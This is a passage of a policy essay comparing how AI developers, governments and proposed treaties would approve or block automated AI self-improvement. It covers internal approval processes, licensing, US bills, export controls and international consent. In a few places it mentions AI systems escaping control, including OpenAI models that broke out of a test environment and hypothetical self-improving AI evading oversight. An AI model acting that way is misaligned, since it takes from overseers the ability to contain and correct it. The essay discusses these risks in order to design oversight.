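The trust's greater power is over the board. Anthropic announced the trust in 2023 with five initial trustees, who would have no financial stake in the company and would choose their own successors. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the directors, and that number was designed to grow to a majority. The trustees could replace directors who tolerated a reckless chief executive, though this would take longer than refusing a single training run. A large enough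 supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. Having these powers also does not show that the trust is independent enough to use them.

When a model is used internally, publication and external review could come after the work has started. Suppose Anthropic finishes a model and wants a large group of its agents to start research on the next one. The Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for approving relevant development and deployment decisions, so the work can begin with internal approval. If Anthropic determines that the model's risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The next Risk Report must explain how the company made the decision and whether it still looks reasonable. When Anthropic commissions an external review, the reviewers receive the report within a week of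 the board and the trust receiving it, and have 30 days to comment.

### What Anthropic's AI research threshold triggers

Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated research crossed if either its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (defined as within a factor of five) or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, their combined effect is a ninefold gain. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81-fold. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it observed before AI contributed much to the research.

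Since the July revision, the second test would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other sources of progress ran out, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue without accelerating. This makes sense for a test of runaway growth, but a laboratory could come to depend heavily on automated research without meeting it. Only the first test, full replacement of the research staff, would then remain.

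Crossing the threshold does not add a requirement for anyone new to approve the work. Anthropic plans to keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, assess its models' alignment systematically and pursue ambitious security research. It also plans to have an outside expert review its Risk Reports, and must do so when the public version of a report omits information that a safety researcher would need. It recommends a stronger standard for the whole industry, under which developers should make a convincing argument that their models will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic binds itself to that standard mainly when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, in which case it will delay its own work as needed. In February 2026, it dropped a broader pledge to pause.

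Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, point out that the earlier policy had a lower threshold. If a model could do the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic would have had to write a case explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Williams and Freund suggest that the company could require board approval before deploying models above a certain level of capability, which they consider a relatively easy way to increase accountability.

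### How OpenAI approves its own work

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in force since April 2025, gives the central technical role to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments. Staff test a model and submit the results, and the group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the group examines the planned safeguards. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence or propose stronger protections.

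At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. The Safety Advisory Group generally has a right to be consulted, but its consent is not required. OpenAI states that the decision-maker can act without the group's participation, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying its advice. The decision-maker also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair.

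The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive and can demand reports and review decisions. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The board made the committee independent of management in September 2024, with the computer scientist Zico Kolter as chair and Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman as the other members. The committee gained firmer legal backing in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and made commitments to the attorney general of Delaware. Under those commitments, the committee belongs to the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and can require safety measures, including halting a model's release even if the company's own thresholds would permit it. The wording refers to release, so there is some doubt about how far the power extends to a model that OpenAI uses only for its own research.

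OpenAI has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" when it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" when it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be an agent better than any human research scientist. Another would be a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example four weeks instead of twenty, sustained for several months. Anthropic's test for acceleration requires only a doubling in the speed of progress. The two companies measure progress differently, but if automation tripled the speed of research at both, Anthropic would probably have to declare its threshold crossed, while OpenAI's test of speed would not yet be met.

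At the High level, OpenAI requires strong security against theft and tampering. It does not specifically require safeguards against a misaligned model during large-scale internal use, although it requires them for models with High hacking abilities. At the Critical level, the rule that Segerie cited as a red line takes effect, and OpenAI must halt further development whether or not it plans to release the model. The framework also covers significant agents that OpenAI deploys only internally, if they substantially advance the frontier of capability.

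Astra was the first test of the Critical level, though for hacking rather than self-improvement. OpenAI confirmed the designation in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026. By then it had paused many Astra workloads but allowed some training and evaluation to continue under stricter controls. OpenAI's own teams wrote the new security requirements and judged which work met them, which is how the framework is meant to work.

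Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. If OpenAI makes this a binding rule, it will have an internal checkpoint during training as well as before deployment.

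OpenAI has also divided the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, among existing teams, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

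### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists elements found across the industry, including promises to stop development under certain conditions and some form of internal accountability. The details vary widely, and no other developer describes its approval procedure as fully as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a review when a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels. The company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level, and a corporate governance body must find the case adequate before deployment. For the two levels that concern AI research, this version extended the review to large-scale internal deployments. On paper, this is a clearer check on internal use than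 Anthropic's, because the review comes before deployment. But "corporate governance body" could mean any of several committees. An earlier version gave three councils inside Google and Google DeepMind as examples, and none of them is independent of the company.

Meta and xAI were missing from the 2025 list of developers whose policies covered autonomous AI improvement. Meta's February 2025 framework dealt with cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached a critical level of risk in those areas, but set no threshold for AI research. xAI's August 2025 framework dealt with malicious use and loss of control. Loss of control could include a self-improving system, but the framework had no separate approval procedure for one.

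Little is publicly known about who would approve self-improvement at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI, three of the leading Chinese developers. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed voluntary commitments that included publishing a safety framework and maintaining internal accountability. The commitments let each company choose its own decision-maker.

The table compares the rules at each developer. For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI it relies on their 2025 frameworks.

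| Developer | Who can approve | Who can veto | Who can remove the approver | Internal deployment or only release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if a marginal-risk argument plays a major role | The board can remove the chief executive; the trust elects directors | Both, but public reporting on internal use can follow the decision |
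| OpenAI | Chief executive or a designated person | The board can reverse decisions; the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | The board | Both, for significant internal agents; development must halt at Critical |
| Google DeepMind | A corporate governance body | The same body, by rejecting the safety case | Alphabet's management and board | Both, if internal use is large-scale and the model reaches an AI research level |
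| Meta | Company leadership | No outside body | Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes | Development rules for weapons and cyber risks; no AI research threshold |
| xAI | Company leadership | No outside body | Elon Musk controls the company | No separate procedure for self-improvement |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI | Not publicly known | Not publicly known | Not publicly known | Not publicly known |

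## The case for a national licensing regulator

Every developer that publishes an approval procedure leaves the final decision to people inside the company or on its governing bodies. A licensing regulator would move that decision to a public authority and make AI self-improvement work illegal without a permit. Supporters argue that such an authority answers to voters and courts, and can compel evidence, bind every domestic competitor at once and punish anyone who ignores it.

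### Powers that a company lacks

Competition is the most important reason for a national regulator, because one company's good intentions cannot solve the problem. Suppose two laboratories would both prefer to wait six months before letting agents design their next models, but neither does because each expects to lose customers if it waits alone. If a regulator makes both wait, neither loses ground to the other, and they don't have to trust each other's promises. A national regulator cannot make a laboratory abroad wait, and foreign governments may not accept its licence as proof of safety.

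A regulator could also uncover what companies would rather not disclose. Dave Kasten, a policy commentator quoted in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, pointed out that Anthropic had used Mythos internally for about a month before the US government knew of it. No federal agency had advance visibility when OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in July, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published by the representative's office. Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research organization LawAI concluded that voluntary reports had proved insufficient and asked for the power to investigate serious incidents and more visibility into internal deployments.

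A licensing regulator can fine a company for starting AI self-improvement without a permit even if nothing goes wrong, whereas a court applying liability law awards damages only after someone has suffered harm. If the regulator behaves badly, a company can sue it and voters can remove the government that appointed it, but the public has no comparable power over a chief executive.

### How a licence would run

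No government is known to license AI self-improvement, so any description of such a licence has to draw on related schemes. Suppose a company wants a thousand copies of a new model to spend six months designing the model's successor. The company's application would have to specify the number of copies, the chips they may use, the length of the project and the parts of the training code they may change without human review. Without such limits, the company could treat a licence for one experiment as permission for everything that follows from it.

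The law must also settle who has to apply for a licence. A threshold based on a model's abilities would be hard to write. One AI researcher in a survey of 25 warned that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it corresponds to the danger of an intelligence explosion. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued for regulating large frontier developers as companies rather than particular models or uses, mainly because this would best help policymakers understand the risks. This approach would also suit self-improvement because it could cover a research programme that never produces a public model.

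The company would then submit test results on the model's research ability, a record of past incidents, and proof that it can monitor and stop the agents. It would also have to show that its staff understand the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a way to test this. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as a change to a training recipe, and question the people responsible for it without letting them use AI. The staff must thoroughly understand its design, its behaviour and how they produced it, though they need not explain a model's inner workings better than the rest of the industry can. If they fail, development of that piece and any release that depends on it stop until they fix the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything. The staff can appeal.

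Bodkin and his co-authors consider approval meaningless when the approver doesn't understand the change. They want laboratories to adopt these audits and embed independent auditors, and a regulator could make passing the audits a condition of a licence. That would deal with the employee who approves 200 changes a day without reading them.

The regulator would grant the licence, grant it with conditions or refuse it, and give written reasons. Conditions might cap the number of agents, require human review of any change to the monitoring system, place an auditor in the building and set an expiry date. A refused company could reapply with better evidence, or appeal to a hearing officer and then to a court. In the United States, the appeal might raise free speech objections. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether model weights,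 the numbers that training produces, count as speech, but wants First Amendment protections in any system that licenses them. This problem should be less serious for a permit to do research inside a company than for a permit to publish.

The regulator would revoke a licence if the company breached its terms, submitted false evidence or was found to have a more capable model than its application claimed. To act quickly, it would need the power to suspend the work before hearing the company's objections. The statute should also state what a licence entitles the company to, because courts usually require more procedure before officials take away a right than before they refuse to grant one.

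### The June 2026 order and the export controls on Anthropic

The United States has no AI licensing statute. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directed agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Under section 3(c), the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. Just Security, a journal of national security law, noted that the president could not lawfully have imposed either without a statute.

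The order would do little about self-improvement even if every company cooperated. A model that excelled at AI research but not at hacking would fall outside the definition. And because the 30-day period comes before release, the developer could use the model internally throughout.

Ten days later, the government used a different power. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive barring all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and its own employees, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. According to the statement, the company understood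 that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

The government did not publish the directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identified the Commerce Department's export-control statute of 2018 as the likely basis. The statute lets officials tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. Officials have often used this power for chip sales to China, but never this broadly. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

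The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organizations and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Its letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

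On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of to everyone as planned. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

Writing in the legal publication Lawfare, Adam Conner, a vice-president at the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, calls the result a de facto licensing system. His article, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), lists what outsiders still did not know about the system in October, including which models it covers. He gives his fuller argument in the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). He argues that no single step amounts to a licence, but that together the steps let the president set the standards, choose who gets early access and decide when a company may release a model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should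 Be Done* (2026) had already described the programme as involuntary preapproval on 26 June.

Conner's reading is persuasive for public releases. OpenAI limited a launch two weeks after seeing Anthropic lose access to its own market, and then waited for clearance. But "licensing" overstates the legal position, because a company that refused a request to limit a release would not be breaking any permit rule. It would risk an export directive, which it could challenge in court.

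Neither episode gave the government control over self-improvement. The June directive restricted work inside Anthropic only by nationality, so American researchers could keep using Mythos 5 to build its successor but their foreign colleagues could not. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, warned that a broad reading could require licences wherever foreign employees develop or maintain AI infrastructure. Even under that reading, an all-American team could fully automate its research. Reviewing public releases can also mean examining the wrong model. The America First Policy Institute notes that Fable is a version of Mythos with reduced abilities in several areas, including AI research.

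### State, European and Chinese rules

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover internal deployment, but they require disclosure rather than government approval. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it reviews risks before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state can fine a company that breaks its published promises, but it can't reject the framework. The RAISE Act takes a similar approach and comes into effect in January 2027.

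The European Union has more power once a model is on the market. Its AI Act puts duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to comply. Companies that sign the code assess severe risks, including loss of control, and report to the Commission's AI Office. Some of that work begins during development, so the code partly covers internal use of a model intended for sale. The Act largely doesn't cover a model that a company keeps for its own research, because the duties apply only when a company places a model on the market. Companies don't need a permit to release a model, but the Commission can order them to restrict or withdraw it, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines.

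China comes closest to requiring consent, though only for public services. Under measures in force since August 2023, companies whose generative AI services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, observes that in practice this gives the government a veto over which AI products its citizens can use. But the measures exempt organizations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese laboratory may therefore need official clearance to launch a chatbot but not to use the same model to design its successor.

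### Bills in Congress

Only one of the American bills discussed here would create a licence for self-improvement. Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own objectives, containment or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), the new agency would license both training and deployment. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency, and employees who disabled safeguards or knowingly deployed an unauthorized system would face criminal penalties. As of late September 2026, Khanna had released only a summary of the bill and still planned to introduce it. The ban's reach will depend heavily on how the bill defines self-improvement. If the definition excludes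 any process in which an engineer signs off on each round, the ban will miss most of what companies are likely to do.

The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require every very large developer to hire a federally licensed independent verification organization, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. This organization would have access to unredacted records and would continuously assess whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce, who could suspend development, deployment or internal use of the model. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable on a fresh finding. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, more than twice the roughly $4.6 million in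 daily revenue that the smallest company in the top tier would have.

The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary order work to stop, but the secretary has to justify the order at a hearing, so work continues when the evidence is unclear. Under a licensing system, the applicant has to show that its plan is safe enough, and a regulator in doubt refuses. Such doubt could be common, since Anthropic already finds it difficult to rule out with confidence that a model has crossed its threshold for AI research.

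The details of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also fit self-improvement poorly. Under the Act, a catastrophic risk involves a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Officials would struggle to describe a gradual loss of understanding over twenty generations of models as such an incident. The verifiers would judge safeguards adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. By that test, a company that expected $2 trillion in benefits could justify a 1% chance of $100 trillion in damage, because the expected loss would be $1 trillion.

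The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and lets officials raise that threshold but not lower it. If efficiency improves by 400% a year, the figure Ball takes from Amodei, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 4 × 10²⁵ next year, and the bill would no longer cover it. Successful self-improvement would make this happen sooner.

Two narrower bills would each cover part of the regulator's work. One, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, from Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates models, track how far AI systems are automating AI research. CAISI could ask developers for internal figures, including estimates of the work completed without human review. But it could do so only under agreements between the government and companies that cooperate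 in testing, and it could not refuse permission for anything.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their most powerful systems. The secretary of homeland security could order them to use it, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. If Congress passed this bill and the FRONTIER Act unchanged, the two could conflict, because the FRONTIER Act would make the commerce secretary's orders the only federal means of restricting a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Another bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban "superintelligence", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

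| Rule or bill | Does it reach internal deployment? | Consent or disclosure? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | No duty; developers may submit unreleased models | Voluntary access | Signed 2 June 2026 |
| Export controls on Anthropic | Only use by foreign employees | Consent, through an export licence | 12 to 30 June 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Disclosure | In force since January 2026 |
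| New York RAISE Act | Yes | Disclosure | Takes effect January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Partly, for models intended for the EU market | Disclosure, with power to restrict a model later | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| Chinese generative AI measures | No | Consent, in practice, for public services | In force since August 2023 |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Yes, through the ban on self-improvement | Consent | Planned, not yet introduced, on 29 September 2026 |
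| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Yes | Disclosure and outside checks, with power to stop work | Introduced 23 July 2026; referred to House committees |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Yes, through requests for data | Disclosure | Introduced in August 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Unclear | Power to stop a system | Introduced 23 July 2026 |

In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters would have to reintroduce it. In June, Transformer doubted that the longer draft behind the Act would get far, because House Democrats opposed it and Republican leaders were sceptical. One obstacle is preemption, the replacement of state laws by federal ones. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to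 remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is narrower but would still displace much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

The two leading developers disagree about whether government should be able to block deployments. Under OpenAI's policy blueprint of June 2026, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models but have no power to "approve or block deployments", Transformer reported. CAISI would also measure recursive self-improvement, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Anthropic protested against the June directive but supported a power to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process. Both positions concern deployment, and neither would by itself require a permit to use a model for research.

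### Expertise, delay and capture

A regulator would start with far fewer resources than the companies it supervised. The June draft of the Obernolte–Trahan bill would have given CAISI $100 million a year. A company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier spends at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so CAISI's budget would be at most about 3% of such a company's average annual AI spending. Hiring would also be difficult because most of the people who best understand automated research work for AI companies.

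Regulators can draw on outside expertise, such as that of the private verifiers they would use under the FRONTIER Act. Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have the Department of Energy run standardized and sometimes classified tests for dangers including loss of control, according to Biometric Update. Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) shows no action on that bill since it was referred to committee in September 2025.

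The companies' advantage in knowledge may also shrink as they automate. Bodkin and his co-authors cite an Anthropic estimate that by August 2026 Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work, completing most of a task from a general request. They also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. An examiner does not need to know more than the company to discover that nobody there can explain a change. This answers the objection about expertise well, although the audits are still only a proposal.

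Delay is a more serious problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have 180 days after enactment to write the main rules, and developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks. If Congress had passed the bill on the day of its introduction, those frameworks would not have been due until July 2027. If automated research moves as fast as Ball expects, the rules might take effect after the decision they were meant to govern. Congress could exempt the agency from some of the usual procedures, but companies and the public would then have fewer chances to object to a bad rule.

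Individual decisions can go faster. The administration took 12 days to clear GPT-5.6 for a broad launch after the limited preview, and 18 days to lift its controls on Anthropic. Officials did not publish a technical assessment in either case, so these times may be a poor guide to how long a careful review would take. A company could apply for its permit while still preparing a run, and could still stop its own work at any time.

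Private verifiers and public officials are both at risk of capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would have to prove their independence and report their funding, and a federal watchdog would review the market every year. Verifiers could also lose their licences if models they had verified turned out to be unsafe, unless the developer had ignored their advice. These rules would give verifiers a strong reason to report problems. But developers would still choose and hire them, and a verifier known for refusing to approve models might find few customers. Khanna's auditors, who would report directly to the agency, seem less exposed to that pressure.

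### A secret test

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August 2026 but declined to publish it. According to the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the technology industry, only participating companies know the details. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download.

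Secrecy undermines the accountability that is supposed to justify a public regulator. Voters cannot judge a standard they have never seen, and a company cannot easily show a court that officials applied it unfairly. Conner imagines an administration that secretly treats the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, as a trusted partner. He offers no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would have no way to know if it had.

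Some secrecy is unavoidable because a published hacking test could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass it. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing the level of computing power or capability at which a review begins. The FRONTIER Act would require every emergency order to state its basis, its restrictions and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would receive a copy. The letter of 12 June set out what Anthropic had to restrict but gave no specific details of the security concern, so such a statute would require more openness than the improvised procedure did.

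### The state as customer and competitor

A government that licenses AI research also buys AI products and competes with other governments. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how these roles can conflict. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes" because it feared these would include fully automated killing and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) observed that by June one part of the government considered Anthropic too dangerous for official use, while another thought foreigners should not have its models because they were too dangerous.

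Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the June directive had more to do with this feud than with security. Officials never published evidence that would settle the question, and they lifted the controls within three weeks. But a company that needs both permits and contracts from the same government has good reason to give way in a dispute over either one.

Security agencies also want the technology for themselves. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) cites reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the NSA to conduct offensive cyber operations. The NSA's director decides which models the June order covers. According to Transformer, senior officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies, which would give the state a financial interest in approving their work.

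Courts have given Anthropic mixed protection. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. That ruling came seven months after the designation, and a company waiting that long for a research permit could lose its lead even if it won in court.

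A state's interests could also make it too lenient. The June order is meant to strengthen America's "global AI dominance", and a government with that aim may not want to refuse a project that promises a decisive advantage. In 2026 officials held back public releases, but there is no example from that year of them refusing to let a laboratory automate its research.

When one agency both promotes and regulates an industry, the usual remedy is to separate the roles. The US Atomic Energy Commission did both for nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave licensing to a new commission with no duty to promote the industry. Khanna's proposed agency could follow that model if the final bill made it independent. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would leave the power to stop a model with cabinet secretaries, whom the president can dismiss at any time.

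## The case for requiring an international body's consent

Even an independent national regulator answers to the voters and courts of a single country, but a self-improving AI system that escaped human control could harm people in every country. Supporters of international consent argue that no state can accept that risk on behalf of the rest, and that only a common approver can remove each state's incentive to license its own leading AI developers.

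### Why one state's permission may not be enough

A government can ask its citizens to bear a risk because they can vote it out and will probably share in the gains. People abroad have no vote and may gain nothing. If the American or Chinese government licensed a project that endangers everyone, it would therefore be imposing that risk on billions of people it does not represent.

National regulators also have a reason to approve too many projects. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion in damage worldwide, an expected cost of $1 trillion. If the host country would suffer a quarter of the damage, its own expected cost is $250 billion. If the project would also gain the host country $300 billion and other countries nothing, a regulator that considered only national interests would license it, while a body that counted every country's losses would refuse.

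Competition between states weakens a host country's incentive to refuse a project that risks human extinction, even though its own citizens would die too. Suppose two rival states each host a project with an independent 10% chance of killing everyone. If both states license their projects, the total risk is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. A state that refuses alone reduces the total only to 10% and falls behind its rival. An international body that could stop both projects would remove the risk from both without leaving either state behind.

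Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a partial halt would gain little time. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building AI far beyond human ability. If the United States paused alone, they think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but everyone else continued, they think the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

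Existing international law does not require a state to get consent from the states its activities endanger. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles on transboundary harm, a state that plans a hazardous activity should assess the risk, notify the states it might affect and consult them. If those states still object, it may go ahead. Giving an international body the power to refuse AI self-improvement would require a new agreement.

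The argument applies only to projects that could cause harm on a global scale. It doesn't justify requiring a foreign official's approval for an engineer to use a coding assistant, so an international body would still need a threshold below which national rules or company policy were enough.

### A draft treaty with two vetoes

Scher and his co-authors drafted a fifteen-article treaty governed by an Executive Council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China. The Council could later admit other states, and it would act only by consensus. It would appoint a director-general for four years to lead a Coalition Technical Body, which would carry out the daily work. Either Council member could veto the body's decisions. Other countries could join the treaty, attend a review conference every three years and recommend amendments, but could not vote on them.

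The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs below 10²² would need no approval. For a run between those limits, the developer's government would report the training code, the data and the expected number of operations. Inspectors representing the United States and China would then visit the facility and check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. Both countries' inspectors would have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse or demand changes. If the model later showed worrying abilities, the technical body could pause the run.

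These limits are low. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. Larger clusters would have to be in declared, monitored facilities. The ban would cover several models companies had trained by 2025, including DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The treaty would cover most AI self-improvement through its limits on research. It would restrict work that significantly improves general-purpose AI systems or sharply reduces the computing needed to train them, whether people or AI systems do it. The technical body would classify restricted research as "controlled", which developers could continue under monitoring, or "prohibited". In practice, the treaty would not allow a company to automate the design of its next frontier model.

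Scher and colleagues accept that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they think a limit on computing would not last without a research ban. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer could train it without asking anyone's permission.

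Scher and his co-authors designed their inspections for the AI models of August 2025. They thought that running those models did not obviously do much to advance superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on the training of new ones. That assumption is weaker now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, because a thousand existing agents could look for a better training method without starting a large training run. Scher and his co-authors warn that once AI can automate much of AI development, inspectors would also have to monitor how companies run their finished models, which is more intrusive. A treaty signed in late 2026 would probably need those controls from the start.

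If one country suspected another of a breach, the accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then require more monitoring, make the accused country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. As a last resort, a country with credible evidence could take such action without the Council's prior approval, and the Council would review it afterwards.

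### ControlAI's national boards and OpenAI's shared limits

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, would start with national regulators. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning each country's AI safety institute into an independent authority that issues separate licences for training above 10²⁵ operations, data centres with computing power equal to about 100 H100s, and applications built on licensed models. An AI Safety Board would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown. ControlAI does not specify who would sit on the board, how it would vote or whether any member would have a veto.

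This plan would ban AI systems that improve or develop other AI systems, even below the licensing thresholds. A developer that broke the rule could lose its licences and its models and face criminal prosecution. But each board would decide for its own country, and a government that wanted to attract laboratories could appoint a lenient board. ControlAI's longer plan of 2024, *A Narrow Path*, addresses this by adding a treaty that would set up an international safety commission, a tribunal and a jointly run laboratory.

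OpenAI called for international coordination several times in 2026 but did not design a body with the power to refuse anything. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 8 June 2026) called for an international organization that would help the world slow frontier development "when needed", but specified no membership, voting rule, veto or penalty. The essay also listed building an automated AI researcher among OpenAI's three main goals and predicted that AI systems would do a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. The organization would therefore have to be able to slow one of OpenAI's main projects. That same month, OpenAI opposed giving the American evaluator CAISI the power to block deployments.

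In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed common measurements and incident reports, and a mechanism to make national and international standards complement each other. The company wanted the United States to lead.

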